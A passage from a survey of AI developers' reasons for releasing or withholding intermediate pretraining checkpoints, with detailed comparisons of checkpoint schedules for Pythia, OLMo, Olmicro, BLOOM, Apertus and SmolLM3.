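With only the final weights, a researcher can run a cruder version of this test by comparing the loss on the book with the loss on similar text, but the book may just be easier to predict. Earlier checkpoints provide a baseline for the same book. The method would work best for text that appeared many times in training and poorly for text that appeared only once, because a single exposure among billions of tokens changes the model little and that effect may soon fade.

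Copyright lawsuits can be expensive. Wan, Klyman and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. Lambert wrote on Interconnects that people in the field largely attributed Meta's and Mistral's silence about their pretraining data to litigation over Books3, a collection of copyrighted books. He was writing as an outsider and did not apply this explanation to checkpoints. But a company that withholds its data for legal reasons would have a similar reason to withhold checkpoints, which help others test what the data contained.

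The copyright explanation is weak for developers who publish their training data. Anyone can search OLMo's data for a book, so the model's checkpoints reveal little more about whether Ai2 used it. OpenLM's data was public too. The explanation is therefore most plausible for open-weight companies that disclose little about their training text, but they also have the strongest commercial reasons for secrecy, so outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart.

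### Safety (inferred)

Intermediate checkpoints have not gone through post-training, in which developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, so a user could get harmful text from one more easily than from a finished chat assistant. Developers also cannot take a model back once people have downloaded it. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists this risk among the distinctive properties of open models.

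*Experimental Checkpoints*, a set of experimental versions of the 8B Qwen3 model, comes with a warning that the files have "No Safety Alignment". Users must request access and accept responsibility for what they do with the files. These are an individual's experiments rather than checkpoints from Qwen's own pretraining, so the warning doesn't explain why Qwen's developer, Alibaba, withholds its checkpoints. But the release shows that a publisher can put restrictions on unfinished models instead of keeping them private.

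Safety is a weak explanation for withholding intermediate checkpoints when the developer already publishes its final base model, the model at the end of pretraining. Like the checkpoints, the base model has had no safety training, and it is usually more capable than they are. For example, the European Open Source AI Index, a public database that compares the openness of AI models, lists DeepSeek-V3.1-Base as the starting point for DeepSeek V3.2. Anyone can already download that base model, which is capable and has had no safety training.

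The concern is more serious for developers who publish only the post-trained model. The index lists no base model for OpenAI's GPT OSS, for example. If OpenAI released a late pretraining checkpoint, it would in effect be releasing a base model, which might be nearly as capable as the final version. This would not be a good reason to withhold checkpoints from very early in training, when a model can barely write a coherent paragraph.

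### Lack of demand (inferred)

Most people download a model to use it, and intermediate checkpoints are worse than the final model at almost everything. Publicity also goes mainly to final models. Lambert described Meta and Mistral in 2024 as competing to be seen as the leader in open models, with a large market at stake. Publishing checkpoints does little to help a developer compete for that reputation.

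Some users do want them, though. In the thread *Intermediate checkpoints for research purposes*, a user named maveriq asked Hugging Face for early checkpoints of SmolLM, its family of small models, especially those from between 10 and 50 billion tokens into training. Researchers who can afford only short training runs could then compare their own designs with SmolLM after the same amount of text. Two other users supported the request, and one pointed out that Hugging Face had already used checkpoints from every 100,000 steps for a chart in its announcement. Hugging Face had not replied in the thread by February 2025.

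Asking for checkpoints takes little effort, so a handful of threads doesn't show how many people would use the files. But a small number of requests is also poor evidence of low demand, because researchers may stop asking when they expect a refusal. They tend to choose models that already have checkpoints, and the developers of other models never learn of their interest.

Users who request checkpoints can also cite other developers' releases. A user named ethanc8 asked Ai2 for the OLMo 2 checkpoints, citing the 360 that LLM360 had published for K2. Ai2 was already uploading its own, so the comparison did not cause the release, but it shows that users had begun to expect open developers to match each other's releases.

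### Whether any rule rewards publication

Definitions, rankings and laws could encourage developers to publish checkpoints by rewarding them with a label, a higher score or less paperwork, but few of the main ones do.

The Open Source AI Definition came close to requiring developers to publish intermediate checkpoints. In draft 0.0.7.1, the Open Source Initiative wrote that, where applicable, the published parameters "should include checkpoints from key intermediate stages of training". Draft 0.0.8 changed "should include" to "might include", and version 1.0 kept that wording. In *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Open Source Initiative explains that the definition does not mandate full reproducibility, and that other organisations are free to demand more.

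A stricter definition might not have changed much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none provided the data recipe the definition already requires. Their developers had already given up the official label, or used the word "open" without it.

The Model Openness Framework has the strongest rule. It recommends publishing intermediate checkpoints and requires it for Class I, the most complete of its three classes. White and colleagues say that Class I developers "MUST" release checkpoints and optimizer states from "key intermediate stages", along with the training logs. Publishing only the weights of each checkpoint would not be enough where an optimizer state exists. But the rule sets no minimum number of checkpoints, so a developer could comply with a few that are too far apart to show when most changes happened.

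The reward for reaching Class I is a badge. Developers classify their own models, and other people can dispute the result. A model also needs open licences to qualify for any class. White and colleagues call BLOOM "source-available" because its licence restricts how people may use the model, so it doesn't qualify even though its intermediate checkpoints are public.

The European Open Source AI Index does not mention intermediate checkpoints in its criteria. One criterion is whether the base model's weights are freely available, and releasing only the final weights satisfies it. Apertus, OLMo, Amber and Pythia all have public intermediate checkpoints and appear near the top of the August 2026 list, but the index has no separate category that credits them for releasing checkpoints.

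None of the 100 indicators in the Foundation Model Transparency Index has "checkpoints" in its name. The closest cover whether the weights are open, whether the company has disclosed all stages of development, and whether outsiders can get the training code. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest result in the index's three editions. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, although the indicators also changed.

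Another ranking also shows the lack of incentive to publish checkpoints. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Specification V1.0* awards up to three points for access to a model's weights, and OLMo 3, Llama 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 all receive three. OLMo 3 earns more points for its data and code, but adding 500 checkpoints to an open-weight model would not raise its score in this category.

The EU AI Act offers a more practical benefit. Article 53(2), reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, exempts developers of some open-source models from preparing the technical documentation for regulators and the information for companies building on the model that other developers of general-purpose AI must prepare. To qualify, they must use a free and open-source licence and publish the model's "parameters, including the weights", along with information on its architecture and use.

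The provision doesn't mention intermediate checkpoints and seems to require only the weights of the released model. A developer who publishes 500 checkpoints gets the same exemption as one who publishes a single set of weights. The exemption excludes models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, so the developers of the most powerful open models could not qualify by publishing more.

### Who pays for the models

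Many of the developers that publish checkpoints are non-profits or have public support. Ai2 is a non-profit research institute, and it used LUMI, a publicly owned supercomputer in Finland, for part of the pretraining work on the first OLMo. The cases for which both the funding and the outcome are reasonably clear are:

| Developer and model | Funding or computing | Intermediate checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
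| EleutherAI, Pythia | Non-profit | Published |
| Ai2, OLMo | Non-profit, with some public computing | Published |
| BigScience, BLOOM | Public supercomputer in France | Published |
| OpenEuroLLM, Prelude | EU co-funding and a supercomputer in Italy | Published |
| Hugging Face, dataset experiments | Company | Published, one series after a request |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM | Company | Request unanswered by February 2025 |
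| OpenLM, 7B model | Computing donated by Stability AI | Promised, but not on the main branch by August 2024 |
| DeepSeek | Company | No plans to publish |

These examples are not a random sample, since several come from threads where someone happened to ask. The pattern still fits the developers' aims. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), Ai2 wanted to foster a "science of LLMs", and LLM360 set out to release every intermediate checkpoint it saved. For projects like these, publishing checkpoints is part of the purpose. A company that earns money from its final model, or from services built on it, bears the cost of publishing them while other people get most of the benefit.

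Companies do not all have the same incentives, however. Hugging Face benefits when researchers have more material to share and study on its site. Companies differ widely in how much they disclose. Among the developers of open models in the 2025 transparency index, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Wan, Klyman and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses disclosed considerably more than those selling to consumers or to both. Business customers may want to know how a supplier built its model, but they have little use for an intermediate checkpoint.

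## English-centred models that publish pretraining checkpoints

Much of what researchers know about training dynamics comes from two model families trained mainly on English text, EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo. The table below compares their main releases. It gives the first checkpoint and the spacing between checkpoints in tokens seen, calculated from step counts and batch sizes, and excludes step 0, the untrained model.

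| Release | Sizes | Training tokens | Checkpoints | First checkpoint | Spacing | Also public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 8, from 70M to 12B | 300B | 154 per model | 2.1 million | Doubles until step 512, then 2.1B | Data, exact data order |
| OLMo (2024) | 1B, 7B | 2T to 3T | More than 500 | 4.2B | 4.2B | Data, exact data order |
| OLMo 2 7B, 13B and 32B (2024–25) | 3 | 3.9T, 5T and 6.1T in the first stage | About 930, 600 and 720 at the stated interval | 4.2B or 8.4B at the stated interval | 4.2B, 8.4B and 8.4B | Data |
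| OLMo 2 1B (2025) | 1 | 4T in the first stage | No total stated | 21B | 21B early in training | Data |
| OLMo 2 1B, early training | 1 | First 78B only | 37 | 2.1B | 2.1B | Data |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7B, 32B | 5.9T and 5.5T | No total on the model card | No schedule on the model card | No schedule on the model card | Data |
| Olmicro (2026) | 5, from 275M to 2.7B | 623B to 5.3T | 1,707 in all | Step 1,000 | 6.6B on average | Data, training states |

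### Pythia

Biderman and colleagues built Pythia because their research needed public models of many sizes, all built to the same design, with checkpoints that a user could match to the exact data used in training up to that point, and no existing family met those needs. In 2023 they compared Pythia with six other families. GPT-Neo had 30 checkpoints per model, BLOOM had 8 and OPT had 2, while GPT-2, GPT-3 and T5 had only the final one. Each figure is for the model with the fewest checkpoints in its family, because comparing sizes requires a series of checkpoints for every size. Some models, usually the smaller ones, had more.

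Each Pythia model has a checkpoint at step 0, ten more at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. Those ten fall within the first 1.1 billion tokens. The first version of Pythia lacked these early checkpoints. According to EleutherAI's *pythia-12b*, the team added them when it retrained all the models to remove some inconsistencies. In the first version, three sizes had used batches twice as large as the rest, and only the two largest models had lowered their learning rate to zero. Retraining made no difference to benchmark scores. Both versions are online, so researchers studying Pythia need to state which one they used.

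Pythia has 16 models and 2,464 checkpoints across two sets, the second trained on data without near-duplicates. Within each set, all eight models were trained on the same batches in the same order. At step 50,000 in either set, the 70M and 12B models have been trained on exactly the same text, so a difference between them cannot come from the data.

Biderman and colleagues studied memorisation, a model's ability to repeat a passage from its training data word for word. Because the order of the training data was known, they could test whether a passage's position affected how likely the model was to memorise it. They found that it made no difference. Memorised passages were spread through training much like random events that occur at a steady rate, a pattern statisticians call a Poisson process.

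### OLMo and OLMo 2

The first OLMo models were trained on at least 2 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia. Groeneveld and colleagues published a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps, along with tools that reconstruct the data order. They also trained the 7B model twice, once on a cluster with AMD chips and once on a cluster with NVIDIA chips. By 2 trillion tokens, the two runs had nearly identical test scores. Researchers can check whether a finding from one run also appears in the other, although the batch sizes differed slightly.

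However, OLMo had only two sizes, and its first checkpoint came after 4.2 billion tokens, whereas Pythia has 12 checkpoints before that point. OLMo made it easier to study long training runs, but not the early stages of training.

An updated 7B model followed a few months later. Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 7B April 2024* (2024) describes two stages of pretraining. The first ran for 2 trillion tokens and stopped while the learning rate was still high. The second used 50 billion tokens of better data while the rate fell to zero. The updated model scored 52.0% on MMLU, up from 28.3% for the original. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, and guessing would give 25%. The second stage accounts for only part of the gain. Ai2 found that it added 2 to 3 points to the model's performance, and the first-stage data had also improved.

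With OLMo 2, Ai2 extended the series to four sizes, from 1B to 32B. The Ai2 repository offers checkpoints "at minimum every 1000 training steps", but the larger models were trained with larger batches, so the same number of steps covers more tokens. A thousand steps correspond to 2.1 billion tokens for the 1B model, 4.2 billion for the 7B, and 8.4 billion for the 13B and 32B. The figure for the 32B model is calculated from Ai2's *OLMo-core*, which lists the end of the model's first training stage at step 721,901 and 6.056 trillion tokens.

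The stated interval doesn't match the 1B model's main release. When Ai2 reran the start of training, it saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 37,000. Over the same period, the main release has checkpoints only at step 0 and then every 10,000 steps, so the interval seems to be 21 billion tokens. Perhaps "at minimum" means the interval is never shorter than 1,000 steps. Listing the available branches takes a few lines of code and is a sensible first step for anyone planning a study.

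The rerun covers less than 2% of the 1B model's first stage, but it made the early checkpoints ten times as frequent. The first one still comes at 2.1 billion tokens, after all of Pythia's early checkpoints.

In the last stage of training OLMo 2 7B, Ai2 started three runs from the same checkpoint, each on 50 billion tokens in a different order, and averaged their weights. It did the same with more data for the 13B model, using four runs, and the 32B model, using three. The separate runs are useful for testing how much data order matters late in training. But the final model is not a checkpoint from any of these runs, so a change between a run's last checkpoint and the final model may come from the averaging. The 1B model doesn't have this problem because Ai2 trained three versions and kept one instead of averaging them.

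### Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid

In November 2025, Ai2 set out with *Olmo 3* to publish what it calls the "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint and dataset that went into a model, including the versions produced during post-training. Researchers can follow one model from its first pretraining steps to a system that reasons through problems before answering, which they couldn't do with Pythia or the first OLMo release.

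Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 32B* lists three stages of pretraining: 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens of selected material in each of two parallel runs, and finally 100 billion tokens to train the model to handle long documents. Ai2 merged the two parallel runs before the last stage and averaged four checkpoints at the end of it. The 7B model involved no merging, so it is simpler to use for following a mechanism through to the final weights. The checkpoint names give the stage and step but not the number of tokens seen, so a user who wants to compare them with another series has to look up the batch size.

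Google engineers tested how complete the release is by repeating the first two stages of the 7B model's training on Google's own chips with different software (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026, *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*). Their model matched Ai2's on both the loss and held-out measures. They chose Olmo 3 partly because Ai2 had published its data, settings, checkpoints, logs and test results, which gave them an independent run to compare with. Ai2 staff contributed to the write-up, so this was not an entirely outside test. Few other models are released with enough material for anyone to attempt a similar test.

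In March 2026, Ai2 followed with Olmo Hybrid, which replaces some of the usual attention layers with recurrent layers. A recurrent layer keeps a running summary of the text instead of drawing on every earlier token directly. Ai2 (2026) trained the model on 6 trillion tokens and also released its intermediate checkpoints. Researchers can use these to study whether a mechanism found in transformers, the standard design for language models, also forms in a different architecture.

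### LLM360 and Marin

LLM360 published a large model's whole training history before Ai2 did. It released its first models in 2023, and Groeneveld and colleagues acknowledged that it had similar goals. Its 7B model Amber is close in size to the larger OLMo, so researchers can use both to check whether a result holds across developers. LLM360 later published the whole training history of K2, which has 65 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest OLMo model.

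The number of public K2 checkpoints is unclear. A user asking for OLMo 2's checkpoints cited 360 for K2. That many would take about 47 TB as 16-bit weights, but LLM360 described the collection only as more than 16 TB. LLM360 may have numbered the checkpoints up to 360 but published only some of them.

Marin, a project based at Stanford, has trained a 32B model. Ai2 calls it fully open, but that label doesn't show how many intermediate checkpoints there are or how far apart they are.

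### Why researchers kept using Pythia

Pythia remained widely used long after better models with checkpoints appeared. Hugging Face counted 133,722 downloads of the 12B Pythia model in one month, compared with 5,886 for the 32B Olmo 3 base model. Automated tests and repeated downloads can inflate these numbers, and fewer people have the hardware to run a 32B model. Even so, the gap is large for a 2023 model that its developers say is not meant for use in products.

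Pythia is useful partly because it comes in eight sizes. The smallest has 70 million parameters and runs on an ordinary laptop, so a student can try an experiment on all 154 checkpoints before renting a GPU. The smallest OLMo model has more than ten times as many parameters. Researchers can also compare Pythia's eight sizes to check whether a mechanism appears earlier or later as models grow, a trend that two or three sizes would be too few to establish.

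Pythia checkpoints are also easy to load, needing only one extra argument in a standard library, whereas users initially had to convert the first OLMo checkpoints. EleutherAI also made some technical choices with researchers in mind, such as using separate matrices for reading tokens in and for predicting them, because earlier work suggested that this makes a model easier to interpret.

Pythia's known data order and early checkpoints gave it an advantage that later series did not fully match. Users can reconstruct OLMo's batches too, but only for two sizes, and no OLMo release in the table has a checkpoint before 2.1 billion tokens. Researchers also had a reason to keep using Pythia, because others had already studied it and new results were easier to compare with old ones. Later work repeated the Pythia runs with new random seeds, which added to this advantage.

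### What Pythia's age costs

Pythia's checkpoints cannot show how a model learns some skills, because even the largest Pythia model never learned them. That model scores around chance on MMLU, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*. PyTorchKR's *Olmicro* (2026), a summary of Ai2's technical report, says it also solves fewer than 5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Pythia is therefore much better suited to studying grammar, repetition and simple facts than to studying reasoning.

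Pythia can process only 2,048 tokens at a time, or a few pages of text. Recent models accept far more, so researchers cannot use Pythia to study how a model learns to retrieve a detail from a long document. Pythia was also pretrained in a single stage. Its checkpoints are easier to interpret because the data never changed partway through. However, developers now usually add a final stage of better data, and researchers cannot use Pythia to study how that stage affects a model's mechanisms.

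Training every size on the same amount of text has a less obvious drawback: smaller models get far more training relative to their size. Excluding the weights that represent the vocabulary, the 12B model saw about 26 tokens per parameter, and the 70M model saw nearly 16,000. A mechanism that appears only in the small model could therefore result from its size or from its much longer training relative to size. The shared data order removes another source of confusion, but it doesn't separate these two explanations.

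### Olmicro

Ai2 released Olmicro on 30 November 2026 as a modern counterpart to Pythia. Its five models range from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and accept inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. Ai2 trained them in three stages. The first used between 423 billion and 5.07 trillion tokens, depending on model size, and the other two used 100 billion each.

In the first stage, every model was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, not counting the vocabulary weights, or about 100 times the ratio that the 2022 Chinchilla study found most efficient for a fixed computing budget. Keeping the ratio constant addresses the problem with Pythia's small and large models. In this stage alone, the 2.7B model was trained on 17 times as much text as any Pythia model was in total. The ratio also limits model size. PyTorchKR reports that Ai2 had about 6 trillion tokens of pretraining data, enough at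 this ratio for a model of about 3 billion parameters.

The 1,707 checkpoints come every 1,000 steps, except in the last stage of the four smaller models, where they come every 5,000. The average spacing is about 6.6 billion tokens (total training text divided by the number of checkpoints), three times that of Pythia. Pythia also has more checkpoints, although half of them belong to the second set of models. The first Olmicro checkpoint comes after 1,000 steps on Ai2's schedule, so Pythia is better for studying the start of training.

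A research group could fill that gap because Ai2 has published the data and code. Pretraining the smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on one machine with eight recent NVIDIA GPUs, and the early part of the run would take much less. The group could save checkpoints as often as it liked, as Ai2 did when it repeated the start of the 1B OLMo 2 run. The new run would probably differ slightly from the original. Repeating the largest model's full run would take about a week on 16 such machines.

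Ai2's *Olmicro* collection also offers more for experiments than earlier releases. Ai2 promises the full training state with the checkpoints. At the end of each stage, it lowered the learning rate to zero, then began the next stage from the weights alone with a new optimizer. In Olmo 3, the optimizer's state carried over between stages. Olmicro's approach makes it easier to test a different second stage on any checkpoint from the first. Ai2 is also publishing shorter training runs that compare different architectures.

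The new models are much more capable than Pythia. On Ai2's own set of tests, the 2.7B model averages 56.5 points, close to the 56.7 of SmolLM3 3B, which was trained on more than twice as much text. It is weaker in mathematics and code, where PyTorchKR places it below Qwen2.5 3B. A trend line through the four smaller models predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points, which suggests that findings about average performance can carry over from one size to the next, but doesn't show that the internal mechanisms do.

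Olmicro's architecture may slow its adoption. Four out of five layers are recurrent and the rest use full attention, so the smallest model has two attention layers and the largest has six. Researchers developed many of their methods, including those for finding induction heads, on models that use attention in every layer. They can apply these methods directly to Olmicro's attention layers but will need other tools for the recurrent ones. If a result from Pythia doesn't appear in Olmicro, the cause could also be the different architecture rather than the newer data or longer training. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 are better choices for a comparison with ordinary transformers.

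### How the supply has changed since 2024

In 2024, Groeneveld and colleagues compared the first OLMo with six other models of about 7 billion parameters. Only two of the six, Pythia and RedPajama-INCITE (from the company Together), had public checkpoints. Xu and colleagues kept to small models in their autoencoder study that year partly because public checkpoints were scarce.

The supply of checkpoints is much better than in early 2024, when the largest English-centred series came from Pythia's 12B model, trained on 300 billion tokens. By the end of 2025, there were two 32B OLMo models, each trained on at least 5.5 trillion tokens, and K2, which was larger still. Olmicro adds small models that are good enough for studying mathematics and code.

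But most of this growth comes from one institute, Ai2, which produced every release in the table except Pythia. Its models share much of their data, software and design, so a result that holds for both OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 is weaker evidence of a general pattern than one that holds for both OLMo and another developer's model. The supply of new checkpoints would also shrink quickly if Ai2 changed its priorities or lost its funding.

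Other developers still normally publish only the final weights. When Ai2 introduced Olmicro, it wrote that researchers often have nothing else to work with. PyTorchKR makes the same point about recent small models. It adds that developers trained those in the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families partly to imitate larger models, so even with checkpoints it would be hard to tell what they learned from text and what they learned from the larger models.

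### Models above 30 billion parameters

At least five models with more than 30 billion parameters have public intermediate checkpoints. Three are English-centred: OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3 32B and K2 65B. The other two, Apertus 70B and BLOOM 176B, are multilingual. Marin 32B may be a sixth. The number of checkpoints varies widely, so some studies would be possible with only some of these models.

The best English-centred models with published checkpoints come fairly close to open-weight models of similar size and age. In Ai2's model card, Olmo 3 32B scores 61.6 in mathematics and 40.0 in code, compared with 64.7 and 48.3 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B. Olmo 3 leads by 79.8 to 68.5 on questions that require a written answer. It also beats the larger Apertus by more than 15 points in both mathematics and code. For studying how a capable model of this size develops, Olmo 3 is a reasonable substitute for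 an open-weight model without published checkpoints.

It is a poorer substitute for the strongest open-weight models of late 2026. Qwen 2.5 dates from 2024, and the Chinese developers that lead in open weights have since released much stronger models. DeepSeek has said it has no plans to publish its pretraining checkpoints, and Alibaba publishes none for Qwen. Their largest models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the weights process each token. All five models in the count are dense, meaning all the layers' weights process every token, so researchers cannot use their checkpoints to study how a very large model learns to divide work among its experts.

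Ai2 may narrow this gap. Wiggers (2026) describes new training software for mixture-of-experts models in *Introducing Olmo-core 3*, and says that it can scale into the trillion-parameter range and that the next generation of Olmo will use it. Publishing many checkpoints at that size would be expensive. One set of 16-bit weights for a trillion-parameter model takes 2 TB, so 500 checkpoints would take a petabyte, or about 14 times as much as for a 70B model.

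## Multilingual models that publish pretraining checkpoints

At least four families of multilingual models have public pretraining checkpoints: BLOOM, Apertus, SmolLM3 and Prelude. A EuroLLM developer has given checkpoints to one research group, but it is unclear whether anyone else can download them. Other open multilingual projects, such as Lucie, Viking, Salamandra and LLM-jp, may also have published some.

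Unlike most of the English-centred series, the four families come from different developers, so a result that holds in two of them is less likely to depend on one team's data or software. But the families also differ in languages, size and checkpoint spacing, so a difference in results between two of them could have many causes.

Researchers who compare multilingual models have few intermediate checkpoints to work with. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured how far 21 models share representations across languages. Four of its five model families were multilingual, but it used intermediate checkpoints from only two, BLOOM and SmolLM3.

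The first table below describes the four public families. The second describes their checkpoints and two other series that are not public or were not yet public when their developers announced them.

| Model | Sizes | Languages | Non-English share | Training tokens | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 560M, 1.1B, 1.7B, 3B, 7.1B, 176B | 46 | About 70%, probably including code | 341B (366B for the 176B model) | Documented dataset by dataset | RAIL, which restricts some uses |
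| Apertus (2025) | 8B, 70B | 1,811 | Not on the model card | 15T | Scripts to rebuild it | Apache 2.0 |
| SmolLM3 (2025) | 3B | 6, with some training on 3 more | About 12% | 11.2T | Public | Apache 2.0 |
| Prelude (2026) | 9B | 36 | About 20% | About 10T | Public, except the annealing data | Apache 2.0 |

| Series | Status | Checkpoints | First checkpoint | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 560M and 1.1B | Public | 8 each | 0.5B | 5B, 47B, then 52B |
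| BLOOM 1.7B, 3B and 7.1B | Public | 8 each | 1B | 9B, 42B, then 52B |
| BLOOM 176B | Public | 21 | Probably 5B or less | 21B, then 4.2B for the last three |
| Apertus 8B | Public | No total on the model card | 210B | No schedule on the model card |
| Apertus 70B | Public | No total on the model card | Not on the model card | No schedule on the model card |
| Apertus 1.5, 8B and 70B | Announced in July 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
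| SmolLM3 | Public | 118, plus 10 from long-context training | 94.4B | 94.4B |
| Prelude | Public, but no total stated | Up to 497 | 20.1B if every save is online | 20.1B if every save is online |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | Given to researchers by a developer | 26 | About 48B | About 150B on average |

A small non-English share can still be a lot of text. About 12% of SmolLM3's training data is multilingual web text, which comes to 1.3 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as any BLOOM model was trained on in total. Prelude's 20% comes to about 2 trillion tokens, but they are divided among 35 languages, for an average of 57 billion each. SmolLM3 has at most eight non-English languages, with an average of about 170 billion each. In both models, the common languages certainly have far more text than the rare ones.

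### BLOOM

BLOOM is the oldest of the four and has the widest range of sizes. BigScience (2022) lists 46 natural languages in its training data, but some have very little text. Hindi makes up 0.7% of the data, Swahili 0.02%, and Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, 0.00002%. If these shares apply to tokens, the 350 billion unique tokens include about 2.5 billion in Hindi, 70 million in Swahili and 70,000 in Tumbuka, which is less text than a typical novel contains. Checking a language's share first would help anyone studying how BLOOM learns it.

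Each of the five smaller models has eight listed checkpoints. For the 560M and 1.1B models, they come at steps 1,000 and 10,000 and then every 100,000 steps up to 600,000. For the 1.7B, 3B and 7.1B models, they come at steps 1,000 and 10,000 and then every 50,000 steps up to 300,000. BigScience used batches of 256 sequences for the two smallest models and 512 for the other three, with 2,048 tokens per sequence. One thousand steps therefore correspond to:

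560M and 1.1B: 1,000 × 256 × 2,048 ≈ 0.52 billion tokens

1.7B, 3B and 7.1B: 1,000 × 512 × 2,048 ≈ 1.05 billion tokens

The larger models have twice the batch size and half as many steps between checkpoints, so from the third checkpoint onwards, all five sizes have checkpoints at the same token counts. These are about 52, 105, 157, 210, 262 and 315 billion tokens, and the final models are at 341 billion. In principle, a researcher can compare all five sizes at the same points in training, which none of the other families allows.

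Holmström and colleagues found five pairs of identical files among the 40 checkpoints, so fewer points are usable. All five sizes have an intermediate checkpoint outside these pairs only at 52 and 157 billion tokens.

The converted figures may also be slightly too high. A repository note on Hugging Face equates step 337,500 of the 7.1B model with 341 billion tokens, whereas multiplying the steps by the batch size gives 354 billion. BigScience probably used smaller batches at the start of the run. If so, the conversion overstates the token counts of that model's later checkpoints by about 13 billion. The difference matters little when comparing BLOOM's checkpoints with each other, but it could matter when matching them to those of another model family.

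BigScience's *BLOOM LM* (2022) lists 21 checkpoints for the 176B model, one every 5,000 steps up to step 90,000 and then three more at steps 91,000, 92,000 and 93,000. These are easy to overlook. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) gave the number of public BLOOM checkpoints as 4 to 8, depending on the model's size, which fits only the smaller models once the duplicates are removed.

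A full batch for this model held about 4.2 million tokens, so most of its checkpoints are 21 billion tokens apart. If every batch had been full, the model would have trained on 398 billion tokens by its final step, 95,000, but BigScience gives the total as 366 billion. Smaller batches at the start would again explain the difference. Counting back from the end in full batches puts step 10,000 at about 10 billion tokens, so the first checkpoint, at step 5,000, probably comes at 5 billion or less.

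BLOOM has no separate annealing stage. BigScience lowered the learning rate gradually on a schedule planned for 410 billion tokens, and training ended before the rate reached its minimum. A sudden change late in the run is therefore unlikely to come from the learning rate, although the rate does differ between any two checkpoints after the first few billion tokens. BigScience finished training the 176B model on about 25 billion tokens of repeated text, which would have started at around step 89,000. The model's last four public checkpoints come after that point, so they are a poor choice for studying how it responds to new text.

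The intermediate checkpoints are still online. BigScience's *bloom-7b1-intermediate* repository, for example, holds those of the 7.1B model under the same RAIL licence as the final model.

### Apertus

Apertus covers far more languages than any of the others. It comes from the Swiss AI Initiative, a collaboration between the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the supercomputing centre CSCS. Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509* lists 1,811 languages and 15 trillion tokens of pretraining text for both the 8B and 70B models. Swiss AI's multilingual tests cover around a hundred languages, so for most of the 1,811, a researcher would first have to test how well the model has learned the language.

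Apertus's intermediate checkpoints are on branches of the same repository as the final weights. According to Swiss AI, they have the same permissive licence, which allows commercial use. The model card does not give their number or spacing. When Körner and colleagues tested the 8B model, the first available checkpoint came at 210 billion tokens. That is only 1.4% through Apertus's training, but it is more text than the smaller BLOOM models had seen after 60% of theirs. If the later checkpoints were also 210 billion tokens apart, there would be about 71 in total, though only the repository's list of branches would show the actual number.

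Swiss AI publishes scripts that reconstruct the training data. It also respects website owners' requests not to train on their text, including requests made after the text was collected. To find out which text preceded a checkpoint, a user therefore has to rebuild the data, and 15 trillion tokens require a great deal of storage and processing. The mix of web text, code and mathematics also changed in stages during training, so a user comparing distant checkpoints needs to know which stage each came from.

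Apertus also differs from the other families in its technical design. It uses AdEMAMix, an optimizer related to Adam, and a new activation function (the formula each layer uses to transform its intermediate values). If a mechanism forms earlier in Apertus than in BLOOM, the cause could be the data, the optimizer, or the activation function.

Swiss AI released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, after training the original 8B model on another 4 trillion tokens and the 70B on another 2 trillion. Public AI, which hosts Apertus internationally, announced in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) that a second series of intermediate checkpoints would follow "in the coming weeks".

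The new checkpoints would extend the original series to 19 trillion tokens for the 8B model and 17 trillion for the 70B. Because the added data includes images and audio as well as text, they could show whether representations shared across languages change when a model also learns to process pictures and speech. They would not show the effect of training on more text alone. Access is slightly more restricted than before, since users have to log in, accept a usage policy and share their email address to download the final 8B model, according to Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*.

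### SmolLM3

Hugging Face had left a request for early SmolLM checkpoints unanswered as of February 2025, but it published a long series for SmolLM3 later that year. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3 Checkpoints* (2025) lists one checkpoint for every 40,000 steps, or 94.4 billion tokens. Training had three main stages, each with a different mix of web text, code and mathematics:

| Stage | Steps | Tokens seen by the end | Checkpoints |
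|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 3,450,000 | 8.1T | 86 |
| 2 | 3,450,000 to 4,200,000 | 9.9T | 19 |
| 3 | 4,200,000 to 4,720,000 | 11.1T | 13 |

Ten more checkpoints, 9.4 billion tokens apart, come from two later stages that extended SmolLM3's maximum input to 64,000 tokens. Hugging Face also published a checkpoint from each step of post-training. Of the four families, SmolLM3 is the only one whose developers have described a public series of checkpoints from pretraining to the finished assistant.

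Most of these checkpoints are easy to compare because they have the same learning rate. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, the learning rate rose for the first 2,000 steps, stayed constant, and then fell to zero over the last 10% of training. The decline would have begun at about step 4,250,000, after roughly the first 105 checkpoints. The change from stage 1 to stage 2 came before the decline, so if a mechanism changes there, the new data mix is a much more likely cause than the learning rate. At the start of stage 3, the data and the learning rate changed at almost the same time, so their effects are harder to separate.

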